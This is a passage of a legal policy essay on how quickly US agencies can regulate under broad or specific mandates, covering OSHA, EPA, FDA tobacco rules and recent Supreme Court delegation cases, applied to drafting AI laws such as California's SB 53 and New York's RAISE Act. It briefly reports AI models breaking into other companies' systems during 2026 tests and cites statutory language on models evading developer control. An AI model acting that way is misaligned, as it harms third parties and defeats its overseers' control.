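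It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the list, because Congress also switched to technology-based standards, which may well have mattered as much. If Congress had named the 189 substances but kept the 1970 health standard, the EPA would have faced the benzene problem 189 times and would probably have missed most of its deadlines.

An AI statute could borrow this method by requiring every developer to match the safety practices of the best ones, even before anyone has proved how much risk is acceptable. But this would work only for hazards that some developer already controls. There are also so few frontier developers that the "best five" might be most of the industry.

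The 1990 law has done more to protect the duty to regulate than to keep the rules strict. In 2025 Congress cancelled a 2024 rule that had kept large emitters of seven especially persistent pollutants under the stricter standards even after they reduced their emissions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed 2024 amendments that had tightened limits on coal-fired power plants, though the older standards remain.

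### The first addition to the list

Congress expected the list to become outdated, so it told the EPA to review it periodically, let the agency add any substance that "may present" a threat to health, and allowed anyone to petition for a change. The 1990 law therefore also contains a broad power, much like the one the EPA had barely used before. By 2005 the agency had removed four entries. EPA's *Amendment to the Clean Air Act Section 112 List* (2021) announced the first addition, 1-bromopropane, a solvent that manufacturers use in metal degreasing, adhesives and furniture foam production.

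A solvent trade association and New York State's environmental department had petitioned for the addition about a decade earlier. The Act gives the EPA 18 months to grant or deny a petition. According to the EPA's chronology, it published a draft of its reasons in 2017, granted the petitions in June 2020, and added the substance to the list effective 4 February 2022. It then had to write emission standards for the plants that release the substance. E&E News reports that the agency believes that no statutory deadline applies to those standards, and that nobody can challenge the listing in court until they are issued.

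Congress had declared the original 189 substances harmful by vote, but the EPA had to make the scientific case for the next one itself, and no fallback applied if it took too long. In the model from the first section, the list raised q, the chance that existing law covers a hazard, for chemicals that people already worried about in 1990. For a new chemical, q was close to zero, and the agency's response time, A, was about ten years.

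Some members of Congress are again trying to add pollutants to the list through legislation. A 2026 bill would add PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals, and would cover every PFAS with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, much as the DEA defined fentanyl variants by their structure. Another bill would add hydrogen sulfide, a single, well-known gas.

For sudden disasters, Congress combined a list with a general duty. A chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, and another in West Virginia injured hundreds the next year. The 1990 amendments therefore required the EPA to list substances that are dangerous in an accident and to make plants plan for the worst case. They also imposed a general duty on owners to identify hazards, run a safe facility and limit the damage from any release. This duty also covers "any other extremely hazardous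 substance", and the EPA can penalize violations without first updating the list. For a catastrophic risk, this seems a better model than the list of 189, because the regulator can act against a plant even if its chemical is unlisted.

### Workplace safety standards

A general duty helps less when the hazard is new. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, enforces a similar duty on employers. It used that duty against Walmart after a crowd of shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But OSHA must show that the industry recognised the hazard, and its officials told the Government Accountability Office that they cannot always use the duty when a hazard is just emerging.

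OSHA also has a broad power to write standards and has been very slow, but the explanation for the EPA's early failure does not apply to it. OSHA's statute has nothing like the listing decision that triggered a strict standard and a short deadline for the EPA. GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, including 39 months after the proposal. The slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

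Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main explanations: more procedural requirements since 1980, changes in priorities, and demanding review by the courts. OSHA must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that compliance is technically and economically feasible for each affected industry. In the late 1990s, it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, to a standard for repetitive strain and similar injuries, and neglected other standards. Congress then cancelled the standard.

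The fastest of the 58 OSHA standards took 15 months. It set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 airborne substances at once, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Congress faced no such requirement when it added 189 chemicals to the Clean Air Act in 1990. A legislature can therefore act on many substances at once where courts make an agency justify each one, although the legislature may take decades to start.

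OSHA also has an emergency power. It can issue a standard that takes effect at once and lasts six months if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of the standards, at least in part. It then issued no more emergency standards for nearly 30 years. In the 1983 case on asbestos, OSHA projected from long-term studies that a lower exposure limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain and noted that a permanent standard was due within a year. OSHA issued the permanent standard in June 1986, 32 months after starting work.

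That is discouraging for a regulator whose evidence is a simulated blackout, since scientists knew far more about asbestos than anyone knows about cooperating AI agents. The agency that regulates mines has done better with almost the same legal test. GAO reported that the agency had issued five emergency standards since 1987, none of which had been challenged in court. It oversees a single industry and must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so its staff know the hazards firsthand. Courts also review its standards more leniently.

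| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bromopropane in the air | Petitions, about a decade before the listing | 1990 | Listing, February 2022; emission standards to follow | None; the EPA holds that challenges must wait for the standards |
| More than 400 substances at work | October 1987 at the latest | 1970 | January 1989 | Struck down in 1992 |
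| Asbestos at work, stricter limit | 1983 at the latest | 1970 | Emergency standard, 1983; permanent standard, June 1986 | Emergency standard struck down |

Deadlines seem to have helped OSHA issue standards faster. Congress or a court had set a time frame for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures and may have set deadlines for the more urgent cases.

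The evidence on deadlines is less favourable in wildlife protection. Many decisions to protect a species are due within a year of the proposal, unless the agency gets an extension. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, found that the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with virtually all of its other rules. They suggest that the agency may face few consequences for missing the deadline. Endangered species rules are also more controversial and need more science, so they may have taken even longer without the deadline.

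### Does procedure slow agencies down?

Many legal scholars share Dickinson's view that procedure has ossified rulemaking. If they are right, a legislature could help agencies act faster under a broad mandate by removing procedural steps. Yackee and Yackee tested this view on 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the time from proposal to final rule for rules proposed up to 1975 and for later ones, because scholars usually date ossification from the mid-1970s.

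Rulemaking did slow down. The department had finished about 90% of the earlier proposals within a year, but only about 65% of the later ones, and it took two years to finish 90% of those. Yackee and Yackee still consider the evidence for ossification weak. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it finalised nearly 88% of its proposals, compared with nearly 89% before. Only 17 rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010), an earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found signs that procedural constraints speed up rules at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages.

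Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that these tests miss the problem. Agencies do much of their work before the proposal, since courts reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. Most rules are also routine, and nobody claims those are slow. Pierce is concerned with the hundred or so economically significant rules a year. Pierce also objects to using 1975 as the dividing line, because courts had imposed their heaviest demands earlier and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978.

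The best support for Pierce comes from toxic air pollutants. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed the EPA's standards for these pollutants through the whole rulemaking process. Pierce cites its figures for 90 rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce then applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. That estimate is too high, because a rule about a national park rarely needs as much preparation as a rule for oil refineries. Most of the later Interior rules also took less than a year after the proposal, which makes less than four years in total even on Pierce's ratio.

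Studies of other samples fall between these positions. In 2009, GAO reported on 16 major or otherwise significant rules, picked at random from selected offices of four agencies, and warned that they were not representative. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises a Public Citizen study of economically significant rules.

| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to final rule |
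|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 from the Interior Department, 1950–1990 | Proposal | For proposals after 1975, about 65% within one year and 90% within two |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First entry in the regulatory agenda | About 2.5 years on average; almost 4 at the EPA |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Start of the rulemaking | About 4 years on average; range 1 to nearly 14 |
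| Wagner and colleagues | 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants | Start of work before the proposal | About 5.5 years on average |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of work | 7 years and 9 months on average |

Differences in when measurement starts and which rules are counted explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Even when measured only from the proposal, OSHA's rules took more than three years on average, while the Interior Department's usually took less than one. Both agencies used notice and comment, so the stakes and the evidence that a statute demands seem to matter more than that procedure.

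Researchers have had less success showing which procedure causes the delay. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. A 2000 study of 71 cases found that agencies could generally still pursue their goals after courts sent their rules back. Neither study could count rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge the same gap. The EPA's reluctance to list pollutants before 1990 suggests that the gap could be large.

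These measurements also change the results of the model in the first section, which assumed that an agency with a broad mandate needs 12 to 18 months. A rule about dangerous AI would surely be controversial. If the agency needs 48 months, close to GAO's average in 2009, the expected delay in the gridlocked example rises from 17.4 months to 53.4, while the delay under the specific statute stays at 28.8. The broad mandate would then be faster only if the legislature needed more than about 67 months to pass a new law. Congress took longer than that over swaps and toxic air pollutants, so the broad mandate could still be faster, but by a much smaller margin than its supporters might expect. An alarmed agency can also beat the average, as the DEA did with fentanyl variants. But compared with these figures, the 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, are extremely ambitious.

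## How far US courts let Congress delegate

When an agency loses in court, the length of the delay depends on why it lost. If the court finds its reasoning weak, as Judge Collyer did in the MetLife case, the agency can try again with a better record. If the court finds that it never had the power, the agency must wait for Congress to pass a new statute. Challengers seek this second outcome mainly through two doctrines. Under the nondelegation doctrine, they argue that Congress gave away legislative power that it had to keep. Under the major questions doctrine, they accept that the statute is valid but deny that it clearly grants so large a power.

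### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which cannot transfer that power but may let officials work out how to apply a law. The Supreme Court considered how much it may leave to them in *J. W. Hampton* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust tariffs to match the difference between American and foreign production costs, and President Coolidge had raised the tariff on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The justices unanimously upheld the law because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

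The Supreme Court has found only twice, both in 1935, that Congress delegated power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In *Panama Refining*, the Court struck down, by 8–1, a provision that let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas without saying when he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, it unanimously rejected a power to approve "codes of fair competition" for any industry, guided by little more than the aim of reviving the economy. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

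Courts can uphold even a very short instruction from Congress. The Clean Air Act orders the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and all nine justices upheld that instruction in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary. A lower court had suggested that the EPA could save the clause by adopting a narrower standard of its own, but Scalia wrote that an agency cannot repair an unconstitutional statute by choosing to use less of its power. Likewise, if Congress gave an AI regulator too little direction, the regulator could not fix the statute by writing careful guidance of its own. Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance for rules that affect the whole economy than for a technical matter such as the definition of a country grain elevator. Because AI is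 a general-purpose technology, Congress would need to include a good deal of guidance in a broad AI statute.

The Supreme Court rejected the latest challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect money from telephone companies and subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum, and by 2025 the charge had reached nearly 37% of the companies' revenue from interstate and international service. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, found enough guidance in the instruction to raise a "sufficient" amount, because it bars the FCC from collecting too much as well as too little.

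Congress had also described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advanced. The challengers thought this let the agency redefine its own job. Kagan answered that a statute guaranteeing a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC still had to choose services that were essential, affordable and widely used. In an AI statute, Congress could likewise set the purpose and the conditions and let an agency update what the law covers.

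### The dissenters' stricter test

Some justices wanted a much tighter rule. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law of 2006 that made sex offenders register with the authorities. Congress had left the attorney general to decide how it would apply to about 500,000 people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law by 5–3, but Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, wanted to abandon the intelligible-principle test. According to summaries by SCOTUSblog and the American Constitution Society (2019), the dissenters would allow Congress to delegate in only three situations:

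- Congress makes the policy and leaves officials to "fill up the details".
- Congress writes a rule whose application depends on facts that officials find.
- The matter already lies partly within the executive's own powers, as foreign affairs do.

The Supreme Court seemed close to a majority for this test. Justice Alito voted to uphold the registration law but offered to support a wider rethink. Reason quotes him as saying it would be "freakish" to single out one statute before a majority was ready. Justice Kavanaugh did not take part in the case, but when the Court declined to hear a similar one later that year, he wrote that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration".

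But in the 2025 FCC case, only Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent. Roberts voted with Kagan, and Kavanaugh defended the old test. Kavanaugh thought a stricter test might interfere with the President's power to carry out laws. He also thought courts had already addressed many of the worries about delegation by ending deference to agencies and applying the major questions doctrine.

The two sides agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. Gorsuch wrote that an agency would need "far more detailed instructions" to regulate an entire industry. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lower courts may develop this point. An AI law would give them an obvious opportunity to do so.

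Under Gorsuch's test, a ban on AI systems that pose an "unreasonable danger" would probably fail, because it would let officials make the main policy choice of how much danger is reasonable. Congress would have a better chance if it required certain tests for any model that officials find can help an untrained person build a biological weapon, because officials would then be deciding a question of fact, though one that experts might dispute.

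### What the founders did

Both sides also appeal to history. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), the law professors Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that the founders recognised no general ban on delegating legislative power. They say Congress could not give its power away permanently, but could let others make rules as long as it could take the power back. They can cite many early statutes. Kavanaugh's opinion in the FCC case lists several, including a 1790 law that let three officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important". Another law from that year made traders with Native American tribes follow whatever rules the President prescribed.

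Ilan Wurman, also a law professor, replies in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that many such laws concerned government benefits, foreign relations or details, and that members of Congress believed delegation had limits. In 1791, for instance, the House debated whether to let the President choose the routes of post roads. James Madison said giving up this power would violate the Constitution, and the House rejected the proposal. Mortenson and Bagley answer that members also had local reasons to keep control of the routes, and that the final Act still gave the Postmaster General some choice.

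The historian and lawyer Nicholas Parrillo pointed to a tax of 1798 that is harder for Wurman's side to explain. Federal officials could revise the assessed value of private houses and land as seemed "just and equitable", a power that was coercive, domestic and fairly open-ended. One can reply that valuing a house is closer to finding a fact than to making policy. Other defenders of the doctrine argue more from principle than from practice. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), a Cato Institute article, draws on the philosopher John Locke to argue that Congress holds its power by delegation from the people and needs their consent to pass it on.

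Mortenson and Bagley seem to have the better evidence that early Congresses delegated often and broadly. Wurman has good evidence that some members thought there was a line, but much less evidence of where they drew it. The founders' government regulated far less private conduct than today's, as Kavanaugh concedes, so neither account clearly shows how far Congress can delegate to an agency that licenses software.

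### Tobacco and e-cigarettes

In practice, agencies have lost far more to the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. One of the founding cases concerned tobacco. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it lacked the power to regulate tobacco, but in August 1996 it claimed that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and restricted sales and advertising to minors.

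In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, on 21 March 2000, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency, although the statute seemed to cover nicotine because it applied to products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Justice O'Connor reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, and that Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that sales would continue. She did not believe that Congress would delegate such a decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Justice Breyer replied for the dissenters that the text covered nicotine and that the statute's purpose was to protect health.

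Congress gave the FDA explicit power over tobacco on 22 June 2009, nine years and three months after the ruling. The new law named cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA extend it by regulation to any other tobacco product. Statutes commonly let agencies extend their coverage in this way. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites the federal pesticide law, which counts as a "pest" any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

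E-cigarettes were an early test of the new power. In July 2009 the FDA warned that it had found toxic chemicals in samples. One cartridge contained diethylene glycol, the chemical that had made Elixir Sulfanilamide deadly. The agency was already trying to stop imports by treating e-cigarettes as unapproved drug devices. In December 2010 a federal appeals court held that the FDA had to use the tobacco law unless sellers made medical claims. The FDA proposed extending that law to e-cigarettes in 2014 and issued the rule in May 2016. It took effect that August, about seven years after the warning.

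A federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2019. The next year the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled against the FCC's subsidies, rejected a claim that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated the power to extend the law. The express clause therefore protected the FDA well in court, but it did not make the agency act quickly.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

The workplace safety agency OSHA acted much faster on COVID-19 but lost in court. On 5 November 2021 it used its emergency power to require employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker was either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. The rule covered 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save over 6,500 lives in six months. One appeals court suspended it the next day, and another reinstated it on 17 December. On 13 January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*,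 the Supreme Court blocked it by a 6–3 vote.

The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace hazards, whereas people could catch COVID-19 almost anywhere. It also pointed out that OSHA had never issued such a rule in its half century. The dissenters thought that a virus spreading among people who share indoor space was plainly a danger at work, and that Congress had created the emergency power for such crises.

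On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let the health department require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funding. Controlling infection in hospitals was part of that department's normal work. A new AI agency would have no past work for judges to compare its rules with. An older agency that applied an old statute to AI would resemble the FDA in 1996.

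In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a Supreme Court majority first used the name "major questions doctrine". The Clean Air Act let the EPA base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The justices held 6–3 that this phrase did not allow the agency to push the whole industry from coal towards other sources of electricity. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad language so that an agency can respond to new and big problems.

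That is also the usual case for a broad AI mandate. The doctrine therefore poses the most risk to an agency that uses an old general power against a new and serious hazard, as supporters of broad mandates want it to.

| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking by minors | 1964 at the latest, when the Surgeon General reported on smoking and health | June 2009 | FDA rule of August 1996, partly in force from February 1997 | Struck down in March 2000 |
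| E-cigarettes | July 2009 | June 2009, if the FDA extended the law by regulation | August 2016 | Upheld in 2019 and 2020 |
| COVID-19 in workplaces generally | Early 2020 | 1970 for workplace hazards, but not for this rule | Emergency rule, November 2021 | Blocked in January 2022 |

### Tariffs and the emergency powers statute

The justices disagreed about how far the doctrine reaches in a case over President Trump's use of an emergency statute to impose tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports and take many other actions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. In 2025 the President used it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, at one point raising the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v.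 Trump* (2026) that the statute does not authorise tariffs.

Six justices agreed that the Act's text did not authorize tariffs. Congress had listed nine powers over imports and exports without mentioning tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no President had used the Act for tariffs in half a century, and that other laws let the President impose tariffs only within strict limits, such as a maximum of 15% for up to 150 days.

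The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because they are meant to give the President room to respond. The three justices rejected this argument, citing an earlier warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The first emergency declared under the Act, over the hostage crisis in Iran, is still in force after more than four decades. A majority of the Court had rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it stopped the government from cancelling $430 billion of student debt during the pandemic. An AI agency therefore cannot expect a court to read its powers broadly just because the danger is urgent.

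Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case without the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch complained that they had read equally broad language generously when the Biden administration relied on it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, who had all joined major questions decisions before, dissented and argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts's group answered that it does apply to tariffs, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone. They did not decide whether it applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs.

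The likely votes on AI in the table are inferences from these opinions and earlier ones.

| Justices | Approach | Domestic AI rule under vague wording | Order against a foreign AI threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Major questions doctrine, in emergencies too | Probably against the agency | Open |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading of text and context | Often for the agency | Depends on the text |
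| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Major questions doctrine at home but not in foreign affairs | Probably against the agency | Probably for the President |

An agency could try to use the proposed exception by calling its work national security, since dangerous models might help foreign armies or terrorists. In the FCC case, Kavanaugh justified the exception on the grounds that the President has constitutional powers of his own and that Congress usually wants to leave room to respond to changing threats. That reasoning supports limits on exporting advanced chips or a ban on a hostile state's model much better than it supports a rule on how a Californian company tests software for American customers, even if the tests concern weapons. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito voted to block OSHA's COVID-19 rule even though the virus came from abroad.

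The 1977 Act would also be of little help against the AI agents that black out an electricity grid. The President can use it only against a threat that comes mainly from outside the United States, and only over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It would not apply if American companies had built all the agents and sold them to American traders.

### Silence, ambiguity and express delegation

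Most disputes over an agency's power are too small to be major questions, and the main case for these is *Loper Bright* (2024). In it, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

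But the Court also accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency a choice. Congress can do this by expressly letting the agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and reasoned sensibly, but they do not make the choice for it.

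An invented AI statute that requires safety tests for every "frontier model" shows the difference:

- Silence: The statute does not mention AI agents that interact with one another. The agency gains no power from the gap, however much it would like to fill it.
- Ambiguity: The agency claims that a group of cooperating agents counts as one "model". Judges decide whether that is the best reading. They may find the agency's view persuasive but don't have to accept it.
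- Express delegation: The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "or any other system, including a group of systems, that the agency designates by rule" under stated conditions. The agency can now include the group, and judges ask only whether it met the conditions and gave good reasons.

Before *Loper Bright* (2024), an agency facing an unexpected hazard could read an existing statutory term broadly and hope that courts would defer. That is much riskier now, so the drafters of an AI statute have to write flexibility into the text. A flexible adjective such as "reasonable" is also less secure than a power the statute names. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) write in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that *Loper Bright* left several questions open, including how courts should police the discretion Congress has granted. A judge who thinks "reasonable" testing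 has a fairly definite meaning could leave the agency little choice.

### Presidential control of agencies

Until recently, Congress could give broad power to a commission whose members the President could not fire over policy. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and most similar bodies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) by 6–3 and held that the President may remove FTC members at will. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the Court protected the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate case the same day.

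An AI regulator that writes binding rules and sues companies would clearly exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect its leaders from dismissal. The Court left room for Congress to protect the leaders of bodies without such power, which might include one that only investigates AI accidents and reports to Congress.

Presidential control could speed up a regulator if a President alarmed by a warning about AI replaced a chair who refused to act. It could also stop the regulator if a President close to the industry replaced a chair who insisted on acting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* calls the policy consequences "mixed and potentially troubling". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that decisions on matters such as nuclear energy and chemical hazards should rest on expertise as well as on who holds office.

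Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned that presidents now control the very broad powers Congress had given to independent commissions. Congress would struggle to take those powers back. It can grant a power by a simple majority, but the President can veto a bill that removes it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. For AI, this is a good argument for giving a broad power an expiry date, although protection would then lapse if Congress were gridlocked.

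Lawyers disagree about whether *Slaughter* also threatens broad mandates. Roberts called the FTC's task of defining "unfair or deceptive" practices "startlingly abstract", and Gorsuch urged the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch cast doubt on the FTC’s UDAP rulemaking authority* (2026) takes these statements as a sign that some or all of the six conservative justices are becoming more sceptical of very general grants of authority.

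Roberts's argument also supports the opposite conclusion. He mentioned the abstract wording to show that giving content to such a statute is executive work. If it is, Congress does not delegate legislative power by assigning that work to an agency. The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* notes that Kavanaugh's support for the old test in 2025 came with a reservation about independent agencies. He had proposed two remedies, a stricter nondelegation test for those agencies or presidential control over them, and the Court has now chosen presidential control. Gorsuch wrote only for himself. An AI mandate with clear limits therefore seems fairly safe for now.

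### Three clauses for an AI statute

Suppose Congress wants an agency to be able to respond to hazards such as the electricity blackout, and considers three invented clauses:

- The safety clause: "The agency shall ensure that artificial intelligence is safe."
- The harm clause: "The agency may by rule restrict the release or use of AI systems if it finds, after weighing the evidence and the costs, a material risk that they will, alone or together, cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident."
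- The threshold clause: "This Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency may by rule change that number, or replace it with another measure, so that the Act continues to cover the most capable models."

The agency then orders developers to test their agents in groups before selling them to electricity traders.

The order would probably fail under the safety clause. Congress has not explained what counts as AI, how safe is safe enough, or what cost is acceptable. The clause is close to the one in *Schechter*, but judges usually read a vague statute narrowly rather than strike it down. They would more likely hold that the word "safe" does not clearly authorise control over a whole industry, just as OSHA's mandate for "safe and healthful working conditions" did not support its vaccine rule.

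The harm clause gives more guidance than the clause upheld in *Whitman*, and Congress has specified both the power and the kind of disaster it is for. The clause also has limits like those that helped persuade the Court to uphold the DEA's emergency power in *Touby*. The developers' best argument would be about evidence, because the agency would have to use a simulation to show a material risk.

The threshold clause is the safest in court when the agency uses it only to change the number. Van Arsdale and Frazier warn that challengers might treat an agency's definition of "frontier AI" as a major question if Congress had not authorised it, but here Congress has. The clause does not let the agency order group tests, however, so the agency could bring smaller models under the Act and still have no way to make anyone test them together.

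The percentages in this table are rough judgments based on the cases above. They cover only federal law because states such as New York have their own limits on delegation.

| Clause | Nondelegation risk | Major questions risk | Chance that the agency loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety clause | Moderate | High | About 70% |
| Harm clause | Low | Low to moderate | About 30%, mostly over evidence |
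| Threshold clause, to change the number | Low | Low | About 10% |
| Threshold clause, to order group tests | Low | High, because the text grants no such power | Over 90% |

These chances matter more than they did in the first section's model, which added 18 months for a loss in court. That is plausible if the agency can fix its reasoning and try again. After a loss over authority, it has to wait for Congress, which takes 36 months in the gridlocked example. If the agency needs 12 months to act, the expected delay under the safety clause is 12 + 0.7 × 36, or 37.2 months, which is longer than the 28.8 months under a specific statute. Most losses under the harm clause would be over evidence, so the expected delay there stays near the 17.4 months of the original example. Even if every loss sent the agency back to Congress, it would be 22.8 months.

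On these numbers, a broad mandate is slower than a specific statute once the chance of losing in court over the agency's authority exceeds about 47%. A longer rulemaking would lower that threshold. Congress can reduce the risk of losing without predicting how a disaster will happen. The harm clause states plainly how much harm justifies a rule and what the agency may then do, without mentioning electricity, trading or cooperation between agents.

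## California and New York: two frontier AI laws, one with rulemaking power

California and New York have nearly identical laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, differing mainly in how much they delegate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fixes its terms in the statute. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets an office in the state's financial regulator adopt rules "as needed". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 has inspired a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315.

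In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Lawmakers had foreseen that kind of behaviour, but neither California's law nor New York's required developers to report it.

### What the two laws share

The full texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), use the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

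- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but neither sets a required level of safety for models. Companies therefore decide most of the rules themselves. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can tighten its rules after a warning much faster than an agency could, but it can also loosen them just as fast.

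Fines also enforce the companies' promises only weakly. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

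| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's | The same, plus rules to implement the Act and extra reporting requirements |
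| Yearly advice on updating the law | From January 2027, on three definitions | From January 2028, on any part of the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How California dropped a rulemaking clause and New York added one

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. The attorney general would have had to consider several factors, such as whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. Extending the law to poorly funded developers, or to those far behind the frontier, would still have required new legislation. Narrow, express delegations like this one have done best in federal courts.

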